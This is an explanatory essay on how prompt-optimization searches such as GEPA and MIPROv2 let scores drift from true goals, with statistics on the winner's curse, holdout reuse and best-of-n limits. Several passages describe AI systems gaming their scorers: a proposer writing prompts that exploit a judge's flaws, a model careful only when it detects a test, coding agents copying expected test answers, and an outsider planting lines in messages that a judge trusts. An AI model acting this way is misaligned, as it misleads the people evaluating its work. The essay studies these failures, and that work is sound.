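# Regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects when only tens or hundreds of prompts are scored

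## How prompt search works and how a score comes apart from its goal

Prompt optimization is the automatic search for instructions that make a language model do a task better. Developers used to write these instructions by hand, trying one wording after another. In an automatic search, a language model writes new versions, a program scores each one on example tasks, and the optimizer keeps the version with the best score. These searches are small by machine learning standards, and many compare fewer than twenty prompts on a few dozen or a few hundred tasks.

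The true goal of a prompt search is whatever the people running it want from the prompt, whether or not anything measures it. The search uses a proxy score, and the scorer that produces it can be an exact rule, a test suite or a second language model acting as judge. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a number tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. How badly it does so depends on how strongly they optimize, and picking the best of a dozen prompts may not be strong optimization.

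### One round of the search

Most optimizers start from a prompt written by a person. This prompt becomes the incumbent, the one that new prompts have to beat. A round then goes roughly as follows.

1. The optimizer runs the incumbent on a few example tasks, and the scorer marks the results.
2. A language model, the proposer, reads the results, above all the failures, and writes a new prompt: a candidate.
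3. The optimizer runs the candidate on the selection set, the tasks that decide which prompt wins (many papers call it the validation set), and averages the scores.
4. If the candidate beats the incumbent, it takes the incumbent's place, and the next round begins.

DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial from the makers of a programming library for language models, applies this loop to writing haiku. The scorer runs checks such as counting syllables and articles and looking for first-person pronouns, and it can send the proposer a sentence explaining each failure. A small model's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%. The winning prompt restates many of the checks, including "Keep article use minimal." Using few articles was part of the goal, but a quirk of the scorer that nobody wanted could get into a prompt the same way.

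### GEPA and MIPROv2

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the optimizer used in that tutorial. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) splits the example tasks into a feedback set, which the proposer may read, and a selection set, which it may not. Each round, GEPA picks a parent prompt and runs it on a minibatch from the feedback set, three tasks in the paper's experiments. The proposer gets the full traces of those runs (reasoning, tool calls, outputs), along with the scores and any feedback text. It works out which part of the prompt led to which failure and writes a revision. GEPA then runs the revision on the same three tasks. Only a revision that scores higher than its parent on those tasks is scored on the full selection set and added to the pool.

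To choose the next prompt to modify, GEPA records which prompts got the top score on each task in the selection set. It drops any prompt that another one dominates, then picks at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the top score. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive because it solves one task that the others fail. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with this rule and 6.1 points when the search always modified the current best prompt. GEPA uses this rule only during the search. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

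MIPROv2 descends from MIPRO, the optimizer presented in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024). According to DSPy's documentation, MIPROv2 first runs training tasks and keeps the ones with correct outputs as worked examples. Before the search begins, it writes a fixed pool of instructions from those examples, a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code and a random tip such as "be concise". The search then uses Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model predicts from the scores so far which combination of instruction and examples will do well, and the search tries that combination next. Each trial scores one combination on 35 tasks by default. After every five trials, the optimizer scores the combination with the best running average on the full selection set. At the end, it selects the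 best of the fully scored combinations.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that the search can't use past scores to improve its proposals. This partly protects against Goodhart's law, because a MIPROv2 proposer never receives information about how its instructions scored, whereas a GEPA proposer receives it every round. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, the proposer is given the scorer's feedback text word for word, and if the user supplies no separate selection set, the training tasks it sees are also used to choose the winner. MIPROv2 has a smaller version of this problem, because its worked examples are outputs that the scorer passed. If the scorer passes a wrong answer, the optimizer can put that answer in the prompt as an example to follow.

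### What a search budget counts

Optimizer budgets come in units that are easy to confuse. A metric call is one scored run of one candidate on one task (Agrawal and colleagues call it a rollout). A round of GEPA uses about six metric calls if the revision fails on the minibatch. If the revision passes, the round uses one more call for each task in the selection set. A MIPROv2 trial uses 35 metric calls and produces no new instruction.

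A search can make many metric calls to compare very few prompts. An older MIPROv2 example from DSPy chooses among 7 instructions by running 15 trials on 25 tasks each, which takes 375 metric calls before any full scoring. GEPA's light, medium and heavy presets correspond to 6, 12 and 18 candidates. For a program with two prompts and 100 examples, *GEPA in depth* estimates that the presets use about 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 metric calls. Some runs are far smaller. An example in GEPA's code repository caps metric calls at 100, and LangWatch, a software vendor, describes a MIPROv2 run with four candidates that took 52. Seven full scorings used 42 of those calls, which implies a selection set of six tasks.

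Scoring candidate prompts uses most of a prompt search's budget. Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA 3,593 rollouts with Qwen3 8B on IFBench, a benchmark for following precise instructions, and the proposer wrote a new prompt 17 times. The selection set held 300 tasks, so the whole budget allowed at most eleven full scorings, including one for the starting prompt. The search therefore chose among about ten new prompts.

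### Four ways for score and goal to part

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant had proposed these types the year before. In an invented example, a company uses a prompt to sort customer messages among four teams (billing, delivery, returns and technical support). The true goal is for each message to reach the team that can deal with it. To score the prompt, a judge model reads each message and the sorting model's answer, then marks the answer right or wrong. The selection set holds 50 messages, and the incumbent gets 35 right, or 70%.

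**Regressional Goodhart** needs nothing more than an imperfect score. Write U for the proxy score, V for the candidate's true value and X for the error, so that

U = V + X.

Whoever picks the candidate with the highest U picks partly for high V and partly for high X. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, and X averages zero, then the expected true value of a candidate with score u is

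E[V | U = u] = μ + k(u − μ), with k = σ²(V) / (σ²(V) + σ²(X)),

where μ is the average value of all candidates and σ² stands for variance. Since k is below one, the winner's true value probably lies closer to the average than its score does. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, because no inexact measure escapes it.

In prompt search, the error X combines luck in which messages were sampled with the scorer's own persistent error. Suppose the proposer merely rewords the incumbent's opening line and the result scores 80% because these 50 messages happened to suit it. The advantage would vanish on another 50 messages. Now suppose a second candidate adds the rule "treat anything about a parcel as delivery", and the judge often accepts "delivery" for messages that should go to the returns team. This candidate also scores 80%, but it would do about as well on any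 other 50 messages because the judge would keep making the same mistake. It is still an ordinary prompt, since the company's hand-written prompts differed in this same respect, and the judge and the support staff agreed to within a few points across them.

In **extremal Goodhart**, the score stops agreeing with the goal because the search reaches candidates unlike those on which the two were seen to agree. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The score may rest on a simplified relationship that was good enough in the familiar range but fails outside it. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. In the sorting case, a third candidate instructs the model to name every team that might be concerned. The company had only checked the judge on answers that named one team. The judge marks a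 list right if it includes the correct team, so the candidate scores 98%. In practice, every message now goes to several teams and nobody feels responsible for it.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal, even though the two had previously risen together. Suppose the sorting model used to sound confident mainly when it was right, and the judge came to give higher scores to confident answers. A candidate prompt that requires a confident tone on every message would then raise the score without changing how the messages are sorted.

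**Adversarial Goodhart** involves an agent with goals of its own. The agent may be the proposer, if it slips in wording that favours its maker's products, or the model that runs the prompt, if it is careful only when it detects a test. It may also be an outsider. Suppose a firm that files refund claims in bulk learns that the company tunes its prompt on recent messages. The firm starts adding a case code to each claim, with a line stating that billing has already accepted the case. The judge treats the line as true and marks every other destination wrong. The proposer reads those failures and writes a rule that sends anything with a case code to billing for payment. The new prompt scores 86% and sends the firm's claims where the firm wanted them to go.

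### Telling the types apart

Two further measurements would help a lot. The company can score each winner again with the same judge on a held-out set, meaning tasks it did not use to choose the candidate or inform the proposer. It can also ask its support staff, who know where each message should have gone, to mark the same answers. The invented results below show what it might find with 1,000 fresh messages.

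| Winning candidate | Judge, 50 selection messages | Judge, 1,000 fresh messages | Staff, same 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, for comparison | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Reworded opening line (regressional, luck) | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Parcels go to delivery (regressional, judge error) | 80% | 79% | 71% |
| Name every possible team (extremal) | 98% | 97% | 41% |
| Always sound certain (causal) | 84% | 83% | 70% |
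| Case codes go to billing (adversarial) | 86% | 85% | 63% |

Scoring a prompt on fresh tasks with the same scorer removes only the effect of luck. The difference between the first two columns of scores is the prompt's inflation, which is large only for the reworded line. The worst prompt in the table has an inflation of one point. The "generalization gap" that Agrawal and colleagues report for their optimizers is the same kind of difference, because it compares scores on two sets of tasks under one metric. A small gap suggests that luck added little to the score, but it doesn't show whether the metric measures the right thing. That matters little for a maths problem with a known answer but a great deal when the score is a judge model's opinion.

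Persistent error shows up only when the scores are compared with an independent measure of the goal, here the staff. To tell a regressional case from an extremal one, the company also has to know which kinds of answer it had checked the judge on. The parcel rule falls within that range, but the list of teams does not. The boundary is not always this clear, and a company that never checked its judge cannot make this distinction.

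The company also cannot identify an adversary from scores alone. Statistically, the case-code prompt looks like a bad error by the judge. It is adversarial because of a fact about the claims firm, which the company would have to find by asking who gains from the rule and who put the material there.

### Disputes over the labels

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the original proposal, objects that "regressional Goodhart" is not Goodhart's law. In the popular version of the law, a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, but a measure with purely regressional error stays exactly as good as it was before anybody used it. For example, height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so choosing players by height will miss the best player, but a seven-footer is still better on average than someone who is six foot three.

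This objection matters in practice for prompt search. In the formula above, the expected true value rises with the score. If the only error is regressional, and it is about equally large for every candidate, the top scorer is still the best available choice and only its reported score is too high. The team then needs a more accurate estimate, whereas a team whose search has found the list-of-teams prompt needs a different prompt. It is reasonable to keep calling the first situation "regressional", as long as nobody takes the word as evidence that the search has gone wrong.

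The same critic at first thought "adversarial" too broad to be much use. The critic now accepts it as a good category, but still finds it extremely broad next to the others and tries to divide it further, for instance by separating badly shaped incentives from corrupted reporting. The critic had also objected that this type is defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics, but has mostly dropped that complaint because no single formalism seems to fit everything called Goodhart's law. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had themselves described the adversarial type as the least clear, and that failures involving several agents are always single-agent failures underneath, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That fits the table, since "adversarial" names who caused the error, and the error itself can be of any of the other types.

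A proposer that games the scorer because somebody told it to raise the score is hard to classify. Suppose the proposer of the list-of-teams prompt read the judge's feedback, noticed that lists pass, and wrote the rule for that reason. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the person in charge gives an agent the metric as a goal and the agent pursues it, after the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. They count it as adversarial. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses a broader definition of adversarial, which does not require a separate goal and covers any optimizer that actively exploits the gap between score and objective. Under that definition, a coding agent that reads the test program to copy out the expected answers is adversarial, while one that submits a hollow implementation is extremal. On the stricter reading, where an adversary must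 have an aim of its own, the proposer is only a very good searcher, and its prompt is extremal.

The stricter reading is useful because it leads to a prediction. A proposer that games the judge only because its instructions name the score should stop when the instructions describe the true goal, whereas a proposer with an aim of its own would look for another way to achieve it. Instructions vary in practice. GEPA's stock prompt gives the proposer instructions to infer the task, write down facts about the domain and keep any strategy that generalizes. This is closer to a request for a good description of the task than to an order to maximize a number.

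### Noise or exploits

In searches of this size, the winning prompts may usually be lucky, or they may usually exploit the scorer. The two measurements in the table would show which explanation is right. If the winners are mostly lucky, their advantage should shrink on fresh tasks. If they exploit the scorer, it should persist on fresh tasks but shrink when the goal itself is measured.

One view is that luck is the main problem when so few tasks are scored. If a search fully scores ten candidates on a few dozen tasks, the random error in each score is often larger than the real differences between the prompts. (With 50 tasks and a 70% success rate, one standard error is about 6.5 points.) The top candidate's score is therefore probably inflated by luck, a bias known as the winner's curse. With very few tasks, the scores may not separate the best candidates at all. *The Winner's Curse in LLM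 Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) ran MIPROv2 ten times with 16 selection tasks, and three of the runs returned the prompt they had started from. In those three, between six and nine candidates tied for the best score and MIPROv2 kept the first. Ten candidates drawn from a pool of sensible instructions are also unlikely to include one strange enough to break the scorer, so the search rarely runs into extremal effects. On this view, the remedy is to score on more tasks and report the result from a held-out set.

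The argument for expecting exploits even in a small search is that a capable model can find them in few attempts. An exploit is a feature that raises the score through a flaw in the scorer. Blind search finds such a flaw only by chance, but a model that reads the scorer's explanations can work it out and write a prompt to use it. Its fifth candidate may then be as far from ordinary prompts as the millionth random one. The risk therefore depends on the exploit base rate, the probability that a single proposal contains an exploit before any selection takes place, more than on the number of candidates. A candidate with an exploit does not need luck to win. In the sorting case it scores 98%, against 80% for the luckiest prompt without one, and it keeps its lead on every fresh set of messages scored by the same judge. More selection tasks would not help the company here, because they would reduce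 the noise that occasionally lets a prompt without an exploit win.

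## How much of a winning score is noise

The winner's curse arises even if every score in the search is fair, because a candidate with a lucky error is more likely to come first. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

If three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. Whoever picks that option should therefore expect a disappointment of 0.85 standard errors. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to their earlier paper, shows that it shrinks more slowly than they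 first reported. With true values one standard error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, rather than the 0.22 originally reported.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst moves each estimate toward what seemed plausible beforehand, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction of this kind for A/B tests, in which a company tries a change on a random group of users. Companies often overestimate the effects of the changes they choose to launch, for the same reason that winning scores tend to be too high.

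### The best of K candidates

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, by Litao Hu and Yutong Tang, adapts this statistics to loops that keep a new prompt if it scores better than the old one. In one round of their model, the proposer writes K candidates, and the optimizer scores them and the incumbent on the same n tasks. For each candidate,

measured gain over the incumbent = true gain + c + η.

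The true gains vary across candidates around a mean μ, with standard deviation s. Each candidate has its own error η, with standard deviation e. The error c is the same for all K candidates because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent happened to fail two tasks that suited it badly, all K measured gains are too large by the same amount. The model assumes that the true gains and both errors are normally distributed and independent.

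The shared error drops out of the ranking, since adding the same number to every score leaves the order unchanged. It matters only when the optimizer decides whether the top candidate beats the incumbent. The order depends on the true differences and the candidate-specific errors, which together have variance σ² = s² + e². The K scores therefore behave like K draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Write κ_K for the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (κ_3 is the 0.85 above). Then, on average, the winner's lead over the mean candidate is

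- apparent lead: σ·κ_K
- true lead: h²·σ·κ_K, with h² = s²/σ²
- overstatement: (1 − h²)·σ·κ_K

This is Hu and Tang's Proposition 1. The fraction h² is the k of the regressional formula, applied to differences between candidates. Without the shared error, the middle line is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. On a fresh selection set, c averages zero, so the last line also gives the expected overstatement of the winner's gain over the incumbent, before anyone decides whether to accept the winner.

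Suppose a search scores 20 candidates on 24 tasks, and two equally good candidates get different results on 16% of the tasks, or about four of them. Half of the 16%, or 0.08, is the per-task variance of each candidate's own error, so e = √(0.08/24), or 5.8 points. This is well below the 9.4-point standard error of a single score at a 70% success rate, because much of the luck in a single score comes from how hard the sampled tasks are, which affects all the candidates alike.

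If the true spread s is 3 points, σ is 6.5 points and h² is 0.21. With κ_20 at 1.87, the winner appears to be 12.2 points better than the average candidate but is really only 2.6 points better. The other 9.6 points, nearly four fifths of the lead, are noise.

The same calculation for larger searches gives these results. Columns after the first three are in points. The last column assumes that all candidates are equally good (s = 0), so the whole lead is noise.

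| Candidates | Tasks | Metric calls | Apparent lead | True lead | Overstatement | Overstatement, equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 480 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| 200 | 24 | 4,800 | 17.9 | 3.8 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 256 | 5,120 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 256 | 51,200 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. When K is large, κ_K grows roughly like √(2 ln K), so ten times as many equally good candidates raise the overstatement by less than half. The overstatement falls faster with the number of tasks, because e is proportional to 1/√n. Going from 24 tasks to 256 divides it by 3.3 when the candidates are equally good. The searches in the two middle rows require similar resources, but the one with more tasks picks a winner that is truly better by a point, and its score is off by 1.7 points instead of 14.1.

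The calculation assumes that the candidates' own errors are independent. If the proposer writes near copies of one prompt, the copies mostly pass and fail the same tasks. This lowers e, but it also lowers s, which leaves less to gain from the search.

### When noise wastes gains and when it does harm

In this Gaussian model, the top scorer has a higher expected true value than a candidate picked at random, however few tasks the search uses. With perfect scores, the search would find a prompt that is on average s·κ_20 = 5.6 points better than the average candidate. With 24 tasks, the expected gain is 2.6 points, so noise reduces it by about 3 points.

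A candidate that is better than average can still be worse than the incumbent. Suppose the average rewrite makes the prompt 5 points worse. The winner of the 24-task search then appears to beat the incumbent by about 7 points but is really about 2.4 points worse. A negative average is plausible, since most rewrites after the first were harmful in Hu and Tang's runs.

Their Proposition 3 describes the extreme case, in which every candidate is worse than the incumbent by the same amount |μ| (so s = 0) and each round uses a fresh selection set. The optimizer accepts a candidate only when noise exceeds this deficit, which happens with probability p per round. Each acceptance appears as a gain but lowers true performance by |μ|, so true performance falls by p·|μ| per round on average.

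For example, suppose every edit lowers the true score by 2 points, the measured gain has a standard error of 6 points, and the proposer writes one candidate per round. The optimizer accepts 37% of these edits. The measurement error averages zero over all edits but 6.1 points over the accepted ones, so the measured gain of a typical accepted edit is about 4 points. After ten rounds, the recorded gains add up to about 15 points, but the prompt is about 7 points worse than at the start.

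Testing more candidates per round makes this worse. With four candidates, and half of the error variance shared among them, the acceptance probability rises from 37% to about 68%. Using more tasks helps, because noise then outweighs a 2-point loss less often. The proposition holds only while proposals stay as harmful as before, which probably won't last forever, because a prompt that has become bad enough is easy to improve.

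### How large a gain should count

An optimizer can protect itself by asking for more than a bare win. Hu and Tang's Proposition 2 gives the rule that maximizes the expected true improvement from one round. It computes each candidate's expected true gain from all the measured gains, and it accepts the best candidate if that expectation is positive. If the candidates share no error, this amounts to accepting the top candidate when its measured gain exceeds

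τ* = −μ·e²/s².

The threshold τ* is high when edits are usually harmful, when scores are noisy and when candidates barely differ. With the 24-task numbers, if the average edit lowers the score by 2 points, τ* is 7.4 points, so an edit must win by at least two tasks. If the average edit lowers the score by 5 points, τ* is 18.5 points, or at least five tasks. On 256 tasks, the two thresholds fall to 0.7 and 1.7 points. A conventional one-sided 5% significance test on 24 tasks would require about 9.5 points in both cases, because it doesn't account for how good the proposals usually are.

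Keeping every edit that scores better than the current prompt means using a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average edit neither helps nor harms. If edits usually help, as a first rewrite of a one-line prompt often does, the right threshold τ* is negative, and a rule using it would accept an edit even if the measured score fell slightly.

All this assumes normal distributions, a fresh selection set, and known values of μ, s and e. The rule also covers only one round, so it leaves out how an accepted edit changes what the proposer writes next. When the candidates share an error, the single threshold no longer applies. The full rule still multiplies a candidate's lead over the round's average by h², but it discounts the average more heavily, because an incumbent that scored low by chance would inflate every candidate's measured gain.

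The hardest requirement in practice is knowing μ and s. Hu and Tang estimated them from pilot runs in which they scored every candidate on 600 extra tasks. The smallest of those runs had 55 candidates and so needed 33,000 extra metric calls, far more than a typical GEPA run uses in total. A team that can make that many calls could use a larger selection set instead. The benefit is also doubtful, since the rule did not beat plain keep-if-better over their complete runs.

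### Reusing the same tasks

The propositions assume fresh tasks in every round, but GEPA and MIPROv2 score all their candidates on one selection set. By the second round, the search has already used these tasks to pick the incumbent prompt, and the next candidates are rewrites of it.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why using scores on a held-out set to decide what to test next on that set undermines the usual statistics. A held-out score is trustworthy if the analyst chose what to score without looking at the set. An analyst who fixes 20 hypotheses in advance can correct for having tried 20, but one who picks each hypothesis after seeing how the last one scored can't use that correction, because the later hypotheses depend on the data.

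In one demonstration, each data point has 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both the training set and a held-out set of 10,000 points, then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scores over 63% on the held-out set, which is no longer an independent check because the analyst used it to choose the attributes.

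*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyzes how inaccurate scores can become when a machine learning competition reuses the same test items and contestants see only the score of each submission. For k submissions fixed in advance and scored on n test items, the largest error in any score grows like √(log k / n). A contestant who uses earlier scores to choose later submissions can raise it to about √(k/n). To do this, the contestant submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above half, and takes their majority vote on each item. The resulting submission scores well on the leaderboard items but no better than chance on the rest.

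A proposer that writes general instructions can't carry out this attack, because it can't set the answer to each task separately. It can come closer to doing so if it can read the selection tasks, which GEPA allows when the user supplies no separate selection set. The proposer can then write notes on particular tasks into the prompt, which will raise the prompt's score on those tasks but not on others.

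If the proposer never sees the selection tasks and is told only whether each candidate won, it receives much less information about them. Dwork and colleagues derive a guarantee from this by counting the possible histories of a search. A search that makes 19 decisions and accepts at most four candidates has about 5,000 possible sequences of wins and losses. Once the proposer's randomness is fixed, each sequence leads to one twentieth prompt, so correcting for 5,000 prompts is enough. At this scale, however, the correction is too large for the guarantee to be useful. With 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the twentieth prompt's score is within 50 points of its true accuracy when 24 tasks are scored, or within 15 points when 256 are scored. These are worst-case limits, and the typical error should be far smaller.

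Blum and Hardt also explain why reuse often does less damage than the worst case suggests. Their Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, which in one version is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Contestants therefore can't build on small lucky fluctuations. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who check only whether a new model is well above the old best are in effect running this algorithm. A prompt optimizer that accepts even tiny improvements gets only part of this protection.

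Reusing tasks also changes which candidates win. Suppose 20 equally good prompts arrive one at a time, with independent errors and no ties. If each comparison uses fresh tasks, every newcomer has an even chance against the incumbent, and the optimizer replaces the incumbent 9.5 times on average. If the tasks are reused, the incumbent keeps its lucky score. The twentieth prompt then has only a one in 20 chance of winning, because it must be the luckiest of all 20, and the average number of replacements falls to 2.6. The final incumbent is the highest scorer of the 20, and with 24 tasks its score overstates its advantage by 10.8 points, as in the table.

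Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. The incumbent's luck counts against every later candidate. If the incumbent scores 10 points too high, a candidate that is truly 6 points better, with no luck of its own, appears 4 points worse and loses. This unintended acceptance threshold can keep out harmful edits as well as good ones, so it may help when most edits are harmful. In one small trial of theirs, a loop that drew fresh tasks every round finished with a worse prompt.

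Lock-in matters less when later candidates are similar to the incumbent. A lightly edited prompt gives mostly the same answers, so most of the luck in the incumbent's score carries over. The hidden threshold then nearly disappears, but the new prompt's score is inflated too. Hu and Tang's model doesn't show how these effects balance on a reused set.

### Error that more tasks do not remove

The error discussed so far shrinks as n grows, but a judge model's persistent mistakes do not. Suppose these mistakes vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as that of the candidates' true scores. With 20 candidates and unlimited tasks, the winner appears to lead the average candidate by 7.9 points, but its true lead is 4.0. A held-out set scored by the same judge would also show a lead of 7.9 points.

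*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large such an error can become. It examines cases where researchers fit a model to past data, use it to choose a policy, and then use a model to estimate how well the policy will do. Fitting separate models to separate halves of the data removes the winner's curse if the estimates are unbiased, but not if the models share a systematic bias. In a simulation of matching refugees to cities, where no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves, the standard evaluation method still reported gains of around 60%.

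A policy that chooses a city for each person gives the optimizer far more ways to exploit a model's errors than a choice among 20 prompts does. In a prompt search, the top-scoring prompt is still the best choice if the judge's errors are roughly normal, but it may not be if the errors for a few candidates are very large.

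## How far a small search can move and what the proposer adds

A 40-point scoring error does no damage if no candidate triggers it, and a search with few candidates has few chances to trigger it.

### The case for safety in small numbers

Suppose a proposer writes K candidates without seeing any scores, and each candidate independently has probability p of containing an exploit. The winner can contain one only if at least one candidate does, so

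P(winner contains an exploit) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^K ≤ K·p.

This result is elementary probability, not a published finding about prompt search. It holds for any scorer, however flawed, and for any other property a prompt might have. The simpler limit, K·p, doesn't require the candidates to be independent, so it also covers a proposer that writes near copies. If p is one in a million and the search scores 100 candidates, the probability that the winner contains an exploit is at most 1 in 10,000.

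A small search gives little protection against exploits when each candidate has a chance of a few percent or more of containing one. With 20 candidates, the chance that at least one contains an exploit is 64% if the chance per candidate is 5%, and 88% if it is 10%.

Researchers often express limits of this kind as a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new distribution makes each outcome, taken over outcomes drawn from the new distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a request and a scorer picks the best one. They proved that the selected response's distribution differs from the model's ordinary one by at most

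KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value. The same limit applies when the n samples are prompts from one proposer. The limit is 2.05 nats for 20 candidates and 3.62 nats for 100. For comparison, choosing at random from the best 13% of all the prompts the proposer might write gives a divergence of 2.05, and choosing from the best 2.7% gives 3.62. The true divergence can be much smaller. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has only two equally likely responses, and the divergence never exceeds 0.69 however many samples it draws. Selection is limited in the same way when a proposer keeps writing the same few prompts.

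Even a small divergence can allow a large change in scoring error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which compares optimization by training, by selection and by prompt editing, includes a standard inequality that relates divergence to scoring error. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of M points, a divergence of d can change the average error by at most M·√(d/2). With 20 candidates, the divergence can be as high as 2.05, which makes the square root slightly more than one, so the inequality allows the average error to change by the entire range. For a search of this size, K·p is a more informative limit if p is known.

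Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, turns the same reasoning into a design. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the top 5%. This makes any outcome at most 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution would cause on average. With q at 5%, that factor is 20, the same as for picking the best of 20. The best-of-20 rule always takes the highest score it sees, while the quantilizer gives a prompt that scores 98% no preference over one that barely makes the top 5%. Neither rule helps much if the starting distribution is unsafe. If 5% of a proposer's prompts contain an exploit, and those prompts fill the top 5% of the scores, this quantilizer returns an exploit every time.

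### What repeated rounds add

These limits assume that the proposer writes all the candidates in one batch. In a loop, the proposer edits the winner of each round to produce the next candidates, and the factors multiply across rounds.

In a search with 20 rounds of four candidates each, selection can make a given candidate at most four times as likely to become the next incumbent as a random choice would. Over all 20 rounds, selection can make a particular sequence of incumbents up to 4^20 (about 1.1 trillion) times as likely, although the search scores only 80 candidates. This is a direct calculation, not a published result. Beirami and colleagues prove a close analogue for text that a model writes in blocks, choosing the best of n continuations for each block. Their limit on the divergence grows in proportion to the number of blocks. For 20 rounds of four, the corresponding limit is 12.7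 nats, compared with 3.4 for the best of 80 candidates in a single batch.

Searching in rounds can make a multi-step exploit easier to find. Suppose, as an invented example, that an exploit consists of five phrases that must be added in order, and each edit has a 5% chance of adding the next one. If a proposer instead wrote whole prompts from scratch, with the same 5% chance for each phrase, about three prompts in ten million would include all five. A batch of 80 such prompts would contain the finished exploit about once in 40,000 searches. A search with 20 rounds of four edits that keeps a candidate with the next phrase whenever one appears would finish the exploit 31% of the time. Twenty successive edits without selection would finish it 0.3% of the time.

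The example assumes that every phrase raises the score by enough to win its round. Selection in earlier rounds doesn't help find an exploit that raises the score only when complete, and noise in the score may hide small gains. Loops that test one revision at a time also have a much lower limit than 4^20. For the search described earlier, with 19 decisions and at most four acceptances, the corresponding factor is the number of possible sequences of acceptances and rejections, about 5,000.

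### What feedback adds

The limit K·p also assumes that p stays the same throughout the search. If the proposer reads feedback, p has to be replaced by a separate probability for each proposal, and the limit becomes

P(winner contains an exploit) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K,

where pᵢ is the probability that the i-th candidate contains an exploit, given everything the proposer has read by then.

The number of candidates limits how hard the search can select, but not how much the proposer can learn. Suppose each of the first four candidates in the message-sorting example has a 0.1% chance of containing the exploit. The proposer then reads an explanation in which the judge accepts a list of teams as correct, and the chance rises to 20% for each of the remaining 16. Using the p measured at the start would put the limit for 20 candidates at 2%, but the chance that at least one contains the exploit is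 actually 97%. Even without selection, a candidate picked at random from the 20 would contain the exploit 16% of the time.

Since MIPROv2's proposer never sees scores, the chance that a search over seven instructions finds an exploit in their wording is at most 7p, however many trials it runs. GEPA's proposer does see feedback on its prompts, so p measured before the search is a poor guide to p in later rounds. The proposer also learns legitimate rules from this feedback, for example that a parcel sent back by a customer belongs to the returns team.

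The exploit base rate has to be measured for a particular proposer, scorer and set of instructions, because no theorem gives it. The studies of coding agents discussed later measure it for their own tasks.

### How one line can change every answer

Limiting which prompts can be chosen does not limit what the chosen prompt makes the model do. Wahi separates constraints on the text, such as a cap on edits or length, from constraints on behaviour, and points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition may have little effect.

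In the sorting example, suppose the model names several teams on one message in 1,000 under the old prompt, and on every message once a new line asks for every team that might be concerned. The new line moves the behaviour by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, per message. If the company kept the old prompt and selected among sampled answers, it would need about 1,000 answers per message to find one that names several teams, or about 50,000 for the selection set, whereas a prompt search needs only one candidate with the new line.

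This is consistent with the best-of-n limit, which compares the winning prompt with other prompts from the same proposer, not the winner's behaviour with the incumbent's. Wahi gives a similar warning about systems that optimize a prompt and then select the best of several answers to each request. The limit then holds relative to the optimized prompt, and KL divergences can't simply be added to get the distance from the original prompt. The optimized prompt may have made an exploit common before any answers are selected.

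Prompts have an advantage over trained weights, since a person can read the added line before anyone uses it. In this case a reviewer would probably notice the problem. It is harder to notice in other lines, such as a request for particular vocabulary that the judge scores higher.

### How large an exploit has to be

A candidate that the proposer writes to exploit the metric must still outscore the others to be selected. Its chance depends on how much the exploit raises its score relative to the noise in the candidates' scores. The optimizer cannot distinguish an exploit from a real improvement that raises the score by the same amount.

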